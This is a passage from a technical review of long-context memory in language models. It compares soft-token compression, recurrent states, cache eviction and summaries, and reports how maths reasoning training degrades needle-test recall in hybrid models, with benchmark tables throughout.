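Both papers can be right, because they compare different things. Gelada and colleagues' linear models could learn to write and read their states from the beginning. A retrofitted model has to learn this during a short retraining, while the window keeps using attention weights that already work. The August 2026 paper also used windows of up to 512 tokens and didn't match their size to that of the recurrent states.

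The measures also differ. A rough idea of the earlier text helps a model predict many words, and a state can still provide that idea after a window has dropped the text. A needle test requires one exact detail. Results on the two measures can diverge widely. Nazari and Rusch's halved states, for example, did almost as well as the originals on short tasks but much worse at finding hidden sentences. Gelada and colleagues measured only prediction loss, and they acknowledge that nearby words dominate it even in long documents. Their result therefore doesn't show that a state would retain clause 14.3 better than a window of the same size, and both might have lost it after 48,000 more tokens.

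### What soft tokens preserve

By 2024, soft tokens worked well for some purposes and badly for others. In *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B to replace segments of text with gist tokens as they read. With one gist token for every four text tokens, the Llama model scored 40.6 on synthetic recall tests when the gist tokens were spread through the segment and 14.2 when they all came at the end, although the memory was the same size. The original model scored 93.9 with full attention and 91.0 after the same further training without compression, so most of the loss came from compression.

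Deng and colleagues tested what the gist tokens contained by training decoders to rebuild the text that each one replaced. A decoder with 8 billion parameters recovered 77.3% of the original tokens when each gist token replaced four, and 10.0% when each replaced 32. A single-layer decoder recovered 53.9% and 5.1%, respectively. How readable a soft token seems therefore depends on the decoder as well as the token.

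At a compression ratio of eight to one, the model recalled 69.2% of numbers related to the subject of the text and 59.0% of unrelated ones. At four to one, there was no such gap. When recalling a 32-digit identifier, compressed models tended to go wrong partway through. They also made worse predictions just after the end of a segment, where gist tokens had replaced the immediately preceding text. A benchmark score can therefore depend on whether a prompt ends near a segment boundary.

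Feldman and Artzi later showed that a simpler compressor beats the usual design, in which learned tokens follow the text. In theirs, a model reads the whole document with attention in both directions, and the compressor averages each group of neighbouring vectors. The table compares both designs and LLMLingua-2, which deletes words. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers (F1) on questions about single documents of up to 8,000 tokens.

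| Method | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 128 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging neighbouring vectors | 39.7 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| Learned tokens after the text | 33.3 | 19.5 | 17.9 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 20.7 | 12.5 | 8.9 |

The answering model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 43.3 with the full text and 10.1 with none. After normalisation, averaging preserved 89% of the benefit of the text at four-to-one compression, and word deletion preserved 32%. At 128 to one, the model scored slightly lower with the words LLMLingua-2 kept than with no text.

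This is the clearest result in favour of implicit compression, but differences in training account for an unknown part of it. The soft-token compressors were trained jointly with the model that reads their output, on question-answering and summarisation data. LLMLingua-2 was trained on meeting transcripts, and its clipped text went to a model trained on complete documents. A model with some training on clipped text might do much better.

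Letting the encoder attend in both directions improved accuracy, but it also makes the vectors harder to trace. An average taken over clause 14.3 can include information from anywhere in the document, including later clauses. Feldman and Artzi conclude that bidirectional attention is critical for good compression. If so, designers may have to choose between a more accurate memory and one whose parts have known sources.

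### LatentPress and the words it leaves alone

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *LatentPress* that a model can answer questions as accurately from soft tokens as from the full text, at a compression ratio of nearly eight to one. They used LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long conversations between a user and an assistant, and gave the model only the conversations that contained the evidence. Qwen2.5-7B answered 49.0% of the questions correctly from the full text, 50.4% from LatentPress's soft tokens and 18.4% from written summaries.

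LatentPress compresses only the assistant's messages and keeps the user's words in memory as ordinary tokens. When Xu and colleagues compressed both at the same rate, accuracy fell to between 6% and 12%. Increasing the compression of the assistant's messages from 8 to 32 tokens per vector didn't reduce accuracy, which suggests that those messages contributed little to the answers. The main comparison doesn't include a version that deletes them. Until someone runs that test, the result is better evidence for choosing which words to keep than for compressing the rest into soft tokens.

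The written summaries were also shorter, with a compression ratio of about 12 to one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing in words. Still, accuracy on questions about a specific fact the user had mentioned was only 29.7% with the summaries, against 94.6% with the full text. This agrees with the earlier finding that summaries easily lose details. Qwen3-8B answered 34.8% of all questions correctly from its summaries, so the quality of this kind of memory depends heavily on the model.

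Qwen2.5-14B scored 58.0 on LongBench questions when LatentPress compressed the long documents to one vector per four tokens, compared with 47.9 when the model read the full text. Compression can't add information about a document, so the gain probably arose because the compressor was trained on questions from the same datasets and the full-text model wasn't. Even with this training, the score fell to 40.3 at 16 tokens per vector. With a compressor trained on questions about conversations, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.1 at four tokens per vector and 32.9 at 16, compared with 43.8 on the full text.

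### Reasoning training can damage recall in hybrids

Hybrids such as Qwen3.5 can recall distant details well because their softmax layers keep the original cache entries. This ability can get worse later, even when the architecture does not change.

In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied hybrids converted from ordinary transformers. They trained the models further on worked solutions to maths problems, then repeated the needle tests. The table gives HypeNet-9B's accuracy on the second needle test.

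| Version of the model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 64.2% | 95.8% | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| After training on maths solutions | 89.0% | 64.2% | 17.4% | 9.4% |
| Same, with old queries and keys restored | 92.6% | 100% | 44.0% | 19.6% |
| After ordinary instruction training | 86.4% | 97.8% | 88.2% | 78.4% |

The maths training raised the model's average score on GSM8K from 15.3% to 62.3%. But afterwards the model missed more than a third of the needles in texts about as long as the supply contract. Ordinary instruction training caused no such loss. The loss was smaller in the 5-billion-parameter version, where accuracy at 256,000 tokens fell from 93.4% to 83.6%.

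For the third row, Zhou and colleagues restored only the matrices that compute queries and keys in the softmax layers to their weights from before the maths training. At 64,000 tokens, the restored model found every needle, so the damage at this length lay in how those layers match queries with keys. In the 2-billion-parameter version, restoring the matrices that compute values made recall worse. At 256,000 tokens, restoring the query and key matrices in HypeNet-9B recovered only a small part of the loss, so other components must have changed in harmful ways too.

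Their explanation is that worked solutions train attention mostly on nearby tokens. Let $g(\tau)$ be the average strength of the training signal on the attention score between two tokens that are $\tau$ positions apart. They prove that

$$g(\tau)\le C\,e^{-\tau/W}$$

if the text moves through a limited set of reasoning steps, each of which depends only on the one before. *C* is a constant, and *W* sets how quickly the signal fades with distance. Training then adjusts queries and keys to suit nearby pairs and does little to preserve links between distant ones.

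One of their measurements fits this account poorly. They estimated how quickly the links between tokens weaken with distance by measuring how often words recur, and found longer links in worked solutions than in general prose (a scale of 172 tokens against 115). The theorem then implies that solutions should train attention over longer distances than prose does. The comparison with instruction training is stronger evidence that the type of training matters.

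The first row of the table is another reason for caution. Before the maths training, the model found more needles in 64,000 tokens than in 32,000, although the longer text should be harder. A model with little instruction training may fail for reasons unrelated to memory, such as continuing the text instead of answering. So a hybrid that misses the notice period may still have the 90 days in its memory.

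### No comparison under one memory budget

No published study appears to test recurrent states, cache eviction, soft tokens and written summaries under the same memory budget. *Tensor Cache* (2026) comes closest, comparing five designs with the same base architecture and training budget: a full cache, a window, a window with attention sinks, and two that combine a window with a fixed-size matrix memory. In one of these two, the memory receives every token; in the other, it receives only the entries that leave the window.

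All the limited-memory designs use the same window, so any difference between them comes from how they treat older text. The full cache grows from about 0.25 GB at 4,000 tokens to 7.75 GB at 128,000, while the matrix for evicted entries adds only about 0.04 GB to the window. The total memory still isn't exactly equal, and the comparison includes neither soft tokens nor summaries.

In a fuller test, researchers could have each method compress the contract into the same number of bytes before revealing any questions, then ask about single clauses, combinations of clauses and the whole document. Matching both memory and training is hard with recurrent states. A model has to learn to use them, so researchers can't simply add one to a finished transformer.

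### Exact lookup, many-fact questions and summaries

The ranking of methods changes with the task, and the same method can perform very well on one task and very poorly on another. The table gives the scores of the best gist-token design that Deng and colleagues tested with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Full attention | One gist token per 4 tokens | One per 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling exact details | 93.9 | 40.6 | 11.9 |
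| Ranking documents by relevance | 39.9 | 23.4 | 3.1 |
| Answering from retrieved passages | 61.8 | 60.6 | 53.1 |
| Answering questions about long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 37.6 |
| Learning a task from many examples | 62.3 | 70.6 | 36.4 |
| Summarising | 23.8 | 21.0 | 16.1 |

For exact lookup, the safest choice is to keep the original tokens where the model can attend to them, either in a full cache or in the softmax layers of a hybrid. Eviction works only if it keeps the entries the lookup needs, and a short window will almost never contain a clause from 48,000 tokens earlier. If the question is known in advance, selecting the original passage is a good alternative and leaves an exact record of what the model received.

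Questions that depend on many facts are harder for methods that select a few important tokens. *IndexMem* (2026) points out that the useful information may be spread over many tokens with low importance scores, so eviction can delete all of it without removing anything that looks essential. Its remedy combines both kinds of compression. The model attends to the surviving entries and adds a correction from a fixed-size memory of the deleted ones:

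$$o=o_{\text{attn}}+g(q)\,m(q)$$

Here *m*(*q*) is what the memory returns for the query, and *g*(*q*) sets how much of it to add. Someone inspecting the model could list the retained tokens but would still have to decode the correction.

Gist tokens handled some tasks of this kind well and others poorly. Learning from many examples worked well at four-to-one compression, probably because no single example is essential. Performance dropped sharply on document ranking because the model has to judge each document and remember the result. MemAgent's results on very long documents showed that written notes can also work when the model knows the question as it reads. The poor results of summaries on LongMemEval suggest that general notes are much less reliable when the question comes later.

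Summarisation scores in Deng and colleagues' tests fell moderately with compression, from 23.8 to 21.0 at four to one and to 16.1 at 32 to one, although they say that compression barely affects summarisation. The loss is far smaller than on exact recall because a summary can omit most details and still be good. A high summarisation score is therefore weak evidence that a memory kept the contract's notice period, which a good summary might never mention.
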